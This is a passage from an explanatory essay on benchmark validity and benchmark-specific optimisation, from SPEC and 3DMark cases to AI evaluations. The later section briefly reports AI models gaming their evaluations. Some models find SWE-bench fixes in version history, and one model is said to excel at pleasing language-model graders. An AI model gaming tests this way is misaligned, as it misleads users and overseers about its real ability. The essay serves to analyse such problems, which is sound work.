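# Using benchmarks built for other purposes as evidence about AI progress

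## Who benchmarks are built for and what a score can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running them and for turning the results into a score. Engineers use benchmarks to compare processors, graphics cards and AI models, and shoppers use them to choose a laptop. Forecasters also plot the scores against time to estimate how fast hardware or AI is improving, and AI developers and their critics cite them in arguments about whether a model is safe. Many of the benchmarks used in these ways were built to sell chips, help consumers compare products or rank the entries in an academic competition. Their scores may still be good evidence about progress or safety, but that depends on what goes into the scores and what the particular claim requires.

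### How a score comes about

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes SPEC CPU, one of the oldest processor benchmarks still in use, and documents it in unusual detail. The tasks in the 2026 edition are 52 programs, most of them derived from real applications, including a Python interpreter, a chess engine and an ocean model.

A benchmark's run rules set out what a tester may do with it. SPEC supplies source code, which the tester must compile (translate into instructions for the chip), and the compiler's settings affect the speed. For a "base" score, the rules require the same settings for all the programs in a suite, while for a "peak" score the tester may choose settings for each program. The rules also require correct output, because a program that hits an error can finish in half the time after doing only half the work, and a compiler may leave out a loop of a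 billion steps if the output doesn't depend on it.

For the 2026 edition, SPEC timed each program on a reference machine, a Lenovo server with an Ampere chip from 2019. A system's score on a program is the reference machine's time divided by the system's time. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello, so a system that takes 2,956 seconds scores 37,556 / 2,956, or 12.7, on that program.

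To get one number for a suite, SPEC takes the geometric mean: it multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root. Write r for the reference machine's times, a for machine A's and b for machine B's. Then

score of A / score of B = [(r₁/a₁) × … × (rₙ/aₙ)]^(1/n) ÷ [(r₁/b₁) × … × (rₙ/bₙ)]^(1/n) = [(b₁/a₁) × … × (bₙ/aₙ)]^(1/n)

With the geometric mean, the reference times cancel, so A's lead over B does not depend on the baseline. With an ordinary average, it can. Suppose A needs 10 seconds for one task and 20 for another, while B needs 20 and 10. Against a baseline that takes 20 seconds on both, A gets ratios of 2 and 1, B gets 1 and 2, and they tie at an average of 1.5. Against a baseline that takes 40 and 10 seconds, A gets 4 and 0.5, B gets 2 and 1, and A leads by 2.25 to 1.5. The geometric mean is 1.41 for both machines in either case.

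Any average still loses detail. A and B tie even though each is twice as fast as the other on one of the tasks, and somebody who runs only the first task should buy A. SPEC tells buyers in its documentation that the best test is their own application with their own workload, and offers the standard benchmark as a reference point for when that is impractical.

### Who makes benchmarks and who pays

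SPEC is a non-profit whose members include universities and researchers, but also vendors whose products its benchmarks score. New customers pay $3,000 for a licence, and accredited universities pay nothing. Organisations use the results to help choose servers and workstations, and vendors use them widely in their marketing.

The software company Primate Labs makes Geekbench for people comparing phones and computers. Personal use is free. According to Primate Labs' *Geekbench Corporate Licenses*, companies can buy access to the source code, for instance to test unreleased hardware, and a licence to comment on and contribute to future versions. PassMark, another software company, averages results that users of its PerformanceTest program send in, and publishes a "CPU Mark" for each processor. It earns some money from advertisements and paid testing. PassMark's *PerformanceTest for Tender Responses*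 recommends the scores for purchasing, and public bodies do use them that way. Poland's National Science Centre, for example, attached PassMark's chart *New Laptop CPU Performance* (2026) to its tender documents.

3DMark tests graphics hardware, mainly for people who play games. Its maker, UL Solutions, charges technology companies a membership fee and lets them see the source code and give input at every stage. UL Solutions' *Benchmark Development Program* advertises making sure that new workloads "highlight the strengths of your technology" as one of the benefits. Members in the same tier pay the same fee and have an equal voice, which protects rivals from each other. This gives outsiders less protection if all the members want the benchmark to favour the same thing, such as effects that only new graphics cards can handle well.

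Three of the benchmarks concern AI more directly. MLPerf helps buyers choose AI hardware. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium of chip makers, cloud companies and universities funded by its members' dues. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the answer they prefer, and Arena ranks the models by these votes. Voting is free, and Arena makes money by selling detailed analyses of the votes to model developers and other companies. This business reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

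SWE-bench is an academic benchmark that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published in 2023 to compare how well language models repair software. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the model has to write a change that passes the project's own tests. OpenAI released a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, but stopped using it in February 2026.

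A score can be accurate even if vendors fund the benchmark, because vendors know their machines better than anybody and watch one another. But vendors pay for comparisons of products on sale at the same time, and hardly anyone pays for a consistent series over a decade. PassMark recalculates its averages daily and keeps no archive. It advises anyone who wants to cite an old figure to save a copy of the web page.

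### Repurposing, misuse and validity

Repurposing means using a benchmark's scores to answer a question that its makers did not build it to answer, such as fitting a growth rate to years of Geekbench results or treating a model's rank on Arena as a sign of how dangerous it might be. Misuse means drawing a conclusion that the scores do not support. The two overlap, but neither implies the other. A buyer who picks a processor by its overall CPU Mark to run a program that can use only one core is making a mistake, even though PassMark intends the benchmark for buyers like this. PassMark publishes a separate single-core chart for such programs. Repurposing, in turn, can be sensible. SPEC (2026) recommends its test programs to processor designers who want to try out ideas in simulation, which is a very different use from choosing a server to buy.

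The good cases differ from the bad ones in what educational testing calls validity. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a test score. Validity belongs to a particular use of the score, so the same arithmetic test can be valid for placing pupils in a maths class but invalid for choosing accountants. Michael Kane, who worked in the same field, turned this into a procedure in which people write down every step from the score to the decision, state what each step assumes, and examine the most doubtful assumptions most closely.

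Much of the difficulty in evaluating AI comes from qualities like "reasoning", which nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quality a construct, a term from the social sciences. Researchers look for constructs indirectly. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should agree less closely with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

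*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how often the makers of AI benchmarks do this kind of work. The review started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and metric, and what its authors claimed based on the results.

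Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

These percentages come from a sample that leaves out benchmarks companies release without going through a conference, and agreement was moderate on the 46 articles that two reviewers read (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A benchmark may also measure well even if its paper never argues for its validity. But nearly half the articles present no evidence that the benchmark is valid for its makers' own stated purpose, so someone with a different purpose will usually have to find evidence elsewhere.

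Bean and colleagues' worked example shows that a benchmark's validity depends on what its scores are taken to measure. The example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems scored by whether the final answer matches exactly. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but caution that contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, has probably pushed scores up. They are more guarded about treating the same scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

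### A buyer and a forecaster

A buyer choosing between two laptops that score 2,000 and 3,000 points on a benchmark only needs to know which is faster. She would choose the same laptop if every score were replaced with its square or its logarithm, because the order would stay the same. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales of measurement in 1946, called a scale like this ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information.

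The other person is a forecaster. His table gives a typical laptop 1,000 points in 2016 and 4,000 in 2026. He divides the two scores and reports fourfold growth in ten years, which is 14.9% a year, or a doubling every five years. The division makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as seconds or kilograms, where zero means none of the quantity and twice the score means twice the quantity. If the score instead grows with the square of speed, which the buyer would never notice, laptops have only doubled in speed, growth was 7.2% a year and the doubling time is ten years.

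The forecaster also needs a point to mean the same thing in 2026 as in 2016. A constant error does no harm, because if every score in the table is 20% too high, scores still rose by a factor of four. But an error that grows over time distorts the trend. If scores were accurate in 2016 and 20% too high by 2026, true growth was 12.8% a year. A buyer has to worry about errors that differ between brands. Inflating one brand's scores by 20% can reverse the order of two laptops that are 10% apart, but it may hardly affect a forecaster who averages over the whole market.

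Benchmarks that measure time come closest to a ratio scale, at least for their own tasks. If one MLPerf training result is half another, training took half as long, give or take the roughly 2.5 to 5% by which MLCommons says results still vary. Whether the ratio carries over to other work is less clear. PassMark's *I don't understand the results. What do all these numbers mean?* says that double the score means double the performance "some of the time", but not always, because many programs spend part of their time waiting for a disk or a network. If a program keeps the processor busy half the time, doubling the processor's speed cuts its running time by a quarter, which makes it a third faster.

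A benchmark score also depends on how the test uses a chip's cores. According to PassMark's *CPU Test Information*, each of its main processor tests runs on all cores at once. Geekbench 7 uses several cores only where the application it imitates would, according to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench 7 introduces biggest overhaul yet*. Doubling the number of cores can therefore produce quite different gains on the two benchmarks, with each result correct for the tasks that benchmark runs.

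The ratio of two AI scores is not a reliable measure of how much better one model is than another. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 80, the score has doubled. Adding 50 easy tasks that both can solve changes the scores to 60% and 87%, a relative gain of only 44%, though neither model has changed. Arena's ratings come from a statistical model of the votes in which only the differences between ratings matter. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,100 or 1,400 and 1,500, so the ratio of two ratings has no useful meaning.

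### From a score to a forecast

Kane's advice was to write the steps out. For a forecast or a safety claim that starts from a benchmark, they run:

score → performance on the task → general ability → trend over time → conclusion about the future or about risk

A score of 80% on a set of software repairs shows how well an AI model performs that task only if the model would do as well on the same repairs in ordinary conditions. It might do worse if its training data contained the answers, or if its score depended on its harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and perhaps repeated attempts during a test.

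A claim about general ability also requires that the result carry over to similar work outside the test. Bean and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a maths exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on the exam is little evidence of ability to solve problems with awkward numbers.

To show a trend, scores must be comparable across years, which requires matching versions of the benchmark and a selection of products that has not shifted. Drawing a conclusion from the trend then requires a reason to think that it will continue, or that the ability in question is the one that matters for the harm. The laptop buyer needs only the steps up to ability, but the forecaster needs all four, so modest doubts add up. If each step independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

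A score becomes weaker evidence when people are under pressure to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That slightly overstates the problem, because a score reflects partly an ability that is useful elsewhere and partly the peculiarities of the test. People whose sales or reputation depend on the score will raise whichever is easier to raise. This doesn't require bad faith. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams compete on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), reported that AI developers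 had found their own models scoring high by exploiting a benchmark's rules, without necessarily having the ability to match. SPEC tries to limit this with run rules requiring that any method behind a published result also speed up programs outside the suites, but it concedes that the exact line between a legitimate optimisation and one aimed only at the test is sometimes hard to draw.

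## How chip makers tune products to a benchmark

SPEC finds it hard to distinguish ordinary engineering from benchmark-specific optimisation, which raises the score without a matching gain on similar work outside the benchmark. Rivals and reviewers have accused chip makers of such optimisation since the early 1990s. Outsiders can rarely tell what a company's engineers intended, so it is more useful to ask whether a change helps programs outside the test, whether the product still does the same work, and whether the gain remains after a trivial alteration of the test, such as a new file name.

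Only the question about other programs follows directly from the definition, but it takes the most work to answer. A tester has to choose a fair set of other programs and time them with and without the change, which may be impossible to switch off. The questions about skipped work and altered tests are easier to answer, but the evidence is indirect. A product that skips part of the work gets a higher score without being any faster at the task. An altered-test check changes a benchmark in ways that should not matter, to see whether scores fall. The simplest such check is to rename a file. If a gain vanishes after the renaming, it must have depended on software recognising the benchmark.

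The answers can differ for the same change. A change may do all the test's work correctly and still be useless outside the test, or it may keep working however the test is altered and still make the score a poor guide to other programs.

### A matrix program and a video game

SPEC's first suite, SPEC89, had ten programs, most of them real applications. One, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, and it spent 99% of its running time in a single line of code. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a textbook by David Patterson and John Hennessy, SPEC included matrix300 to exercise the computer's memory. The obvious way to multiply large matrices fetches the same numbers from main memory repeatedly, because the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor, cannot hold a whole matrix. A compiler can avoid most of these fetches by "blocking", which means rearranging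 the loops so that the program works on one small tile of each matrix at a time and reuses its numbers while they are still in the cache.

Several companies bought or developed compilers that did this. On an IBM Powerstation 550, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster and had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. Matrix300 then ran 729.8 times as fast as on the baseline machine, while the other programs ran roughly 30 to 140 times as fast. Because SPEC takes a geometric mean, making one of ten programs nine times faster multiplies the overall score by 9^(1/10), a 25% increase. The floating-point score covered only six programs, so the same speedup multiplies it by 9^(1/6), a 44% increase.

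Yet blocking is good engineering. The computer does the same multiplications, and other programs that multiply large matrices benefit too. The method doesn't depend on the program's name, so an altered-test check would probably have found nothing wrong. Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992), called the optimisation legitimate and objected only that matrix300 carried too much weight in the score. John Mashey, an engineer at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, wrote in *gcc as benchmark?* (1995) that compiler writers put "frenzied efforts" into cracking benchmarks, but he gave matrix300 as an example of a benchmark cracked by natural improvements in compilers. IBM's result looks less innocent, however, because it used special compiler settings for matrix300 and one other program, and for none of the rest.

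SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suites. The floating-point score of IBM's top machine fell from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one, Slater (1992) reported in an editorial for the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*. SPEC had changed other programs too, but Slater attributed the drop mainly to matrix300. By Case's figures, one IBM workstation lost 40% of its floating-point score and one Sun workstation lost 17%, so IBM's score relative to Sun's was about 38% higher on the old suite than on the new one. SPEC later introduced baseline reporting rules to limit how much esoteric compiler technology vendors could apply to a general benchmark.

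In 2001, reviewers relied heavily on the frame rate in the game Quake III Arena to compare graphics cards. The graphics chip maker ATI's driver, the software that translates a program's drawing commands for the chip, detected the game and lowered the quality of its textures (the images that cover surfaces), which left the card with less data to move. That October, the website HardOCP changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack". The renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same machine, according to Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*.

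So the card did less work, and the gain disappeared when the game's program file was renamed. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that every buyer got the same driver, that many players turn texture quality down themselves, and that the difference was hard to see without enlarging the picture fourfold. This defence has some merit, because people did play Quake III and did get the higher frame rate. But the number was misleading for reviewers, who were using it to compare how fast cards drew the same picture and to guess how the cards would do in other games.

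By 14 November, ATI had improved on its earlier response with a new driver. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, tested the driver and found image quality identical to that of Nvidia's rival card and a speed difference of under 4%. ATI said its tuning now worked in every game built on the Quake III engine.

### The 3DMark03 audit

3DMark03 was the 2003 edition of 3DMark, which then belonged to a company called Futuremark. It draws four game-like scenes, measures the frame rate in each and combines the results into a score. In a normal run the camera follows a fixed path, so someone writing a driver can find out beforehand exactly which parts of each scene will appear on screen. Companies in Futuremark's paid membership programme also had a developer version, which lets the tester steer the camera freely. Some of them tried this on Nvidia's cards and saw parts of the scenes drawn strangely.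 The websites ExtremeTech and Beyond3D published similar findings.

Futuremark then examined Nvidia's drivers, and its *Audit Report* (2003), dated 23 May, lists eight ways they recognised parts of the benchmark. One detected the loading screen, and the other seven detected particular shaders, the small programs that a game or benchmark sends to the graphics card. A vertex shader calculates the position of each shape's corners, and a pixel shader calculates the colour of each point on the screen.

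Three of the eight mechanisms skipped clearing the back buffer, the hidden area of memory where a card draws each new frame while the previous one is on display. The program tells the card to clear this buffer before it starts drawing. If the new frame will cover the whole screen, a driver can save time by ignoring the command, with no visible difference. If the frame leaves gaps, remnants of older frames show through. In a scene set on a spaceship, Nvidia's driver cleared the buffer only at the moments when the standard camera path showed outer space. A tester who kept the free camera outside the ship could see the stars smear and recover as the driver switched the clearing off and on.

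The driver also added two clip planes, invisible boundaries beyond which the card draws nothing, to an outdoor scene. It placed them just outside the view from the standard camera path, so the card never drew the rest of the sky. The picture looked complete from that path, but the free camera showed the sky ending abruptly. Leaving out what the viewer cannot see is a sensible way to save work, but a real game has to work out what is visible as the player moves. This driver stored the answer in advance, which is possible only when the camera always takes the same route.

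Two more mechanisms replaced the benchmark's pixel shaders for the water and sky in the outdoor scene with Nvidia's own. The new water looked similar but not identical to the original, and it more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems. Futuremark did not work out what the remaining two mechanisms did, but performance fell when it disabled them, by more than half in a separate pixel shader test.

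Futuremark usually needed only a tiny edit to stop the driver from recognising a shader, such as swapping two registers, the slots in which a shader keeps its intermediate values. Suppose a shader holds the brightness of a light in register 1 and the colour of a surface in register 2. If a programmer exchanges the two throughout, the shader does the same sums and produces the same picture, but its text no longer matches what the driver checks for. The edits disabled all eight mechanisms, and Futuremark says it took care that they changed neither the picture nor the speed.

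With the edits in place, in a version called build 330, a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra scored 4,679 points. On the earlier build 320, with the same driver, it had scored 5,806. Futuremark called the difference a 24.1% drop, which is a mistake in the arithmetic:

(5,806 − 4,679) / 5,806 = 19.4%

(5,806 − 4,679) / 4,679 = 24.1%

The score dropped by 19.4%. The 24.1% is the inflation, or how far the old score was above the corrected one. Subtracting 24.1% from the old score of 5,806 would therefore overcorrect it, giving 4,407, which is about 6% too low.

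Futuremark had an interest in the outcome because it sold the benchmark, and Nvidia had left its membership programme and publicly criticised 3DMark03. But others could run both builds and compare the scores. Tom's Hardware tested the same card and driver on build 330 and got 4,729 points, within about 1% of Futuremark's figure.

The total score of an ATI card, the Radeon 9800 Pro, was also 1.9% lower on the new build. That is within the 3% Futuremark allowed for measurement error, but almost all of the loss came from an 8.2% drop in the outdoor scene, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver was recognising that scene too.

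The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03* reported that ATI had tuned its driver to the benchmark's water and sky shaders. ATI's spokesman, Chris Evenden, said that its versions were mathematically identical to Futuremark's, with the instructions reordered to suit ATI's chips. He argued that driver writers do the same for popular games, so a benchmark of game performance should reflect it. If his description was accurate, ATI's card still did the same work, unlike Nvidia's. But the gain disappeared when Futuremark altered the test, and a game could benefit only if it contained Futuremark's shaders. ATI promised to remove the code from its next driver.

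Nvidia's later driver, version 45.23, inflated its scores again on the patched build. In tests by Tom's Hardware, the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra's score rose 21%, from 4,729 to 5,715 points, and the cheaper FX 5600 Ultra's rose 23%, from 2,706 to 3,325. A card from Nvidia's previous generation gained only 2%. The 5900 Ultra's frame rate in the outdoor scene rose from 19.1 to 33.9. Tom's Hardware wrote that the optimisations Futuremark had deactivated were active again.

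That is the most likely explanation, since the new total came within 2% of the old inflated one. The scores don't quite prove it, though, because the scenes with the most demanding shaders would also have gained most if Nvidia had found a better general way of translating shaders for these chips. Somebody would have had to alter the benchmark again to find out, since build 330 had been public since May and a driver writer could study it just as closely as build 320. Altering a test is most informative when the vendor has not yet seen the altered version.

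In September 2003, after talks with the main hardware makers, Futuremark (2003) published rules for drivers. Under these rules, drivers may not detect 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark approves it to work around a hardware error. They also may not change the picture quality that the benchmark requests or use data gathered from 3DMark itself. A general optimisation is acceptable if it benefits applications in general and produces pictures mathematically consistent with those from Microsoft's reference program. Nvidia's clip planes would break these rules, and so would ATI's shuffled shaders, even if ATI's card drew every point correctly.

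Futuremark also answered critics who wanted reviewers to use only real games. It argued that a driver can recognise a game's built-in benchmark and switch the tuning off during actual play, which is nearly impossible to prove without the game's source code. By contrast, the free camera in the developer version of 3DMark had made the clip planes easy to see.

### Intel's compiler and SPEC CPU 2017

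A compiler can recognise SPEC's programs before they run. In early 2024 SPEC attached a note to about 2,600 published results for Intel processors, a count given by Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. The note concerns xalancbmk, one of the ten programs in the integer suites. It converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. According to the note on one result, for an xFusion server, SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler was using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a narrowly applicable transformation. SPEC kept the old results for historical reference and stopped publishing new ones that used the optimisation.

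Michael Larabel of the Linux news site Phoronix estimated that the optimisation had raised Intel's integer speed score by about 9% and its integer rate score by about 4%, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*. The speed score comes from running one copy of each program, and the rate score from running many copies at once. Each score is a geometric mean over ten programs, so if the optimisation affected only xalancbmk, that program ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10) in the speed test and about 1.5 times as fast (1.04^10) in the rate test.

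Intel's next generation of server chips also provides some evidence. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a marked result for the Xeon Platinum 8490H with a later one for the Xeon Platinum 8580, which has nearly the same cores and higher clock speeds. The 8580's tester used a newer version of the compiler, from which Intel had already removed the optimisation. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The two servers came from different makers, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the missing optimisation for one program to slow down.

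SPEC objected because so few other programs could benefit. Nobody accused Intel of skipping work as Nvidia's drivers did, and SPEC's tools check every program's output. SPEC (2020) requires that a method improve performance on programs outside the suites, that the vendor recommend it for a specified class of such programs, and that the tester be able to claim credibly in public that real applications may benefit. A transformation that relies on knowing the dataset as well as the code may not work on a different input file, let alone in a different program, though perhaps some other XML software contained similar code and ran faster too.

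SPEC's more mechanical safeguards did not detect that Intel's compiler was recognising the benchmark. The rules forbid testers to use the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines in the compiler settings, and they do not allow tuning of individual programs for a base score like xFusion's. The optimisation settings published with that result contain no such names and are identical for all four C++ programs, including xalancbmk. In 1991 IBM had needed special settings to speed up matrix300, and anyone could read them in the report. Intel's compiler recognised the benchmark internally, so the published settings did not show it. SPEC has no independent auditors for these benchmarks. It assumes that testers are honest and has other members review results before it publishes them. The xFusion result appeared in February 2023 and carried its note by the end of January 2024.

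The marked results are still usable because SPEC requires testers to report every program separately. The xFusion server's overall score is 997, the geometric mean of ten scores that run from 519 to 2,080, with xalancbmk at 1,800. Without xalancbmk, the mean of the other nine is 934. That figure can be compared with another machine's mean for the same nine programs, and this particular optimisation won't affect the comparison. It doesn't estimate what the server would have scored without the optimisation, because xalancbmk would have been one of its higher scores anyway.

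### Intel's Binary Optimization Tool

Intel's next dispute of this kind is harder to judge. In March 2026 it released the Binary Optimization Tool, which rewrites chosen programs to run faster on some of its newest processors. According to TweakTown's *Intel's new iBOT utility triggers benchmark validity warnings*, Intel studies each program in its labs, finds sequences of instructions that are poorly suited to its chips and reorganises them. On the user's computer, the tool calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the program file changes. If the checksum matches a program that Intel has prepared, the tool replaces the original instructions with the tuned ones. The first list from Intel (2026) contained twelve games and one other program, Geekbench (from version 6.3), labelled "Proof of Concept".

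Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, responded that the tool raised some of the benchmark's individual tests by up to 40% and the overall score by up to 8%. It couldn't yet detect whether the tool had been running, so it put a warning on every Geekbench 6 result from a processor that supported it, including results from people who had never switched the tool on. Then it tested a laptop with a Core Ultra 9 386H. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel's Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* gives the scores:

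| Version and score | Tool off | Tool on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geekbench 6.3, single-core | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
| Geekbench 6.3, multi-core | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| Geekbench 6.7, single-core | 2,938 | 2,937 | 0.0% |
| Geekbench 6.7, multi-core | 16,892 | 17,045 | +0.9% |

Geekbench 6.7 is a minor update, and Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.7* (2026) treats its scores as fully comparable with those from 6.3. Comparing the two versions is therefore a good way to check whether the gain from Intel's tool persists when the test changes, and it disappeared in 6.7. A similar result was close to proof of guilt for Nvidia's drivers, but it is weaker evidence here because Intel's tool recognizes programs by checksum, so any new version of a program stops it from working. Nasir, in *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores*, explains that Intel apparently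 had no tuned code ready for 6.7. A supported game would presumably also lose its gain after an update, until Intel prepared code for the new version.

Primate Labs examined one test, which combines photographs into a high-dynamic-range (HDR) image and ran 28.5% faster with the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reports the instruction counts over 100 runs. Scalar instructions, which handle one value at a time, fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion. Vector instructions, which handle several values at once, rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. The total number of instructions of all kinds fell by 14%. About eight scalar instructions disappeared for each vector instruction added, and Primate Labs says the new instructions operate on eight values each. The counts are therefore consistent with the processor doing all the same arithmetic in batches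 of eight.

Primate Labs accepts that the speedup is real but objects that the tool supports only a handful of applications, so a score obtained with it makes Intel's processors look faster against AMD's than they would be in ordinary use. Geekbench contains varied code because ordinary programs do, and Primate Labs argues that if Intel's engineers tune that code by hand, the score measures "peak rather than typical performance". According to PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*, Primate Labs also complained that Intel's public documents described only the reordering of instructions, and that turning scalar code into vector code goes much further. Starting Geekbench with the tool on took an extra 40 seconds the first time and 2 seconds after that, a delay not included in a score that covers only the tests.

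A reader of Tom's Hardware countered in the comments that HDR processing is the kind of work programmers normally write with vector instructions. If commercial photo editors already use them, Intel's version of the test may resemble those programs more closely than Primate Labs' original does. Someone could check this by timing real photo software on the same processors. Until then, it is fair to doubt whether Geekbench's HDR code is "typical". Even if the reader is right about HDR, that would not justify the overall score, which is meant to represent many other kinds of program.

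Intel's conduct was also quite different from Nvidia's in 2003. It told reviewers in its guide that the tool supported Geekbench. The tool is off by default, and users have to find an advanced mode to turn it on, according to HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results*. HotHardware considered the warning label a little unfair, since an owner of one of these processors has every reason to use the tool wherever it works. The gains in games also appear to be real. By June 2026 the tool supported 19 games, and Intel's *Higher FPS, Smoother Gameplay* claims an average improvement of 12% over the seven newest, with 27% for the best of them. Intel chose the games and made the measurements itself, so the results are weak evidence about games in general. But Nasir writes that Tom's Hardware tested the tool extensively and found it largely consistent.

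Whether this counts as benchmark-specific optimisation depends on whether one considers the whole tool or only the code tuned for Geekbench. The tool also speeds up 19 games, so it is useful outside the test. But while tuning a game makes it faster for its players, tuning Geekbench only improves a score, because people don't use Geekbench for anything else.

For a buyer, the benefit depends on how much of her processor time goes to programs the tool supports. Suppose it speeds up those programs by 12%. If they take up a tenth of her processor time, her total computing time falls by about 1%. An overall speed gain of 5.5% would require them to take up nearly half. That might be true of somebody who mostly plays the supported games, but the share is far lower for the average laptop owner. The benefit could grow if Intel extended the tool to most of the software people use, but all seven of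 the programs it added by June were games.

Geekbench can detect the tool since version 6.7, and Primate Labs marks any result obtained with it as invalid. Intel seems to have accepted this for its advertising. In June 2026, Intel's *Performance Index* used Geekbench 6.7 scores to support the claim that the Core Ultra 9 386H was up to 18% faster than a rival AMD chip in multi-core work.

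## How AI developers' scores come apart from ability

Nvidia's drivers could recognise 3DMark03 only because somebody had written code to do so. A language model's benchmark score can rise without anyone intending it, because the model learns from text and code collected across the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. This makes intent even harder to judge than with chips.

### Four ways to a higher score

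Contamination usually happens by accident. Developers train on enormous quantities of web pages and public code, which can include benchmark questions, discussions and solutions that people have posted. Some benchmark makers put a "canary string", an arbitrary sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them. This doesn't catch copies pasted elsewhere without the string. A developer could also add the test questions on purpose, which would look much the same to outsiders as accidental contamination.

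Training on material that resembles the test is normally deliberate and often reasonable. A company that wants its model to be good at school maths will buy or generate school maths problems, and many will resemble those in GSM8K. Training that teaches a model the peculiarities of one test is more doubtful. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize foundation, and its first two editions ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the foundation reports top scores only on tasks that it keeps wholly or partly private. Yet in 2025 a Gemini model received the grids as plain digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, and ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning named the right ARC colour for each digit. The model had presumably been trained on plenty of ARC material, either the public tasks or imitations of them, even if no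 private task had leaked. ARC Prize suspected that this raised scores but could not tell by how much.

Tuning a harness to a benchmark is deliberate, because someone always chooses the harness. A developer might write a prompt that explains the puzzle format, or a program that generates twenty repairs and submits the most promising one. A harness can also lower a model's score by accident. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 had solved 2.7% of a small version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

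Benchmark makers mostly introduce grading faults by accident, by writing tests that check too little and pass unfinished work, or check too much and reject good work. Models can learn to exploit these faults, because developers train them partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, however they pass. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some models working on SWE-bench tasks had found the official fix by searching the project's version history, because the test environment still contained later versions of the code. When the grader is itself a language model, a model may learn to produce answers that the grader scores highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at this, and warned that the result may not be what the user wanted.

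Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Some tested many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and GSM8K

Writing new questions can show whether a score depends on the old ones. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and in its best-known test, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2019 researchers had been comparing their programs on the same 50,000 images for most of a decade, so some of the designs they kept might have worked well only on those images.

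The team repeated the original procedure as closely as it could. It collected Flickr photographs from the same period as the old ones and paid online workers to pick the images that showed a given category. The share of workers who picked an image, its selection frequency, roughly measures how clearly the image shows the category. The team then chose ten images per category, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old test.

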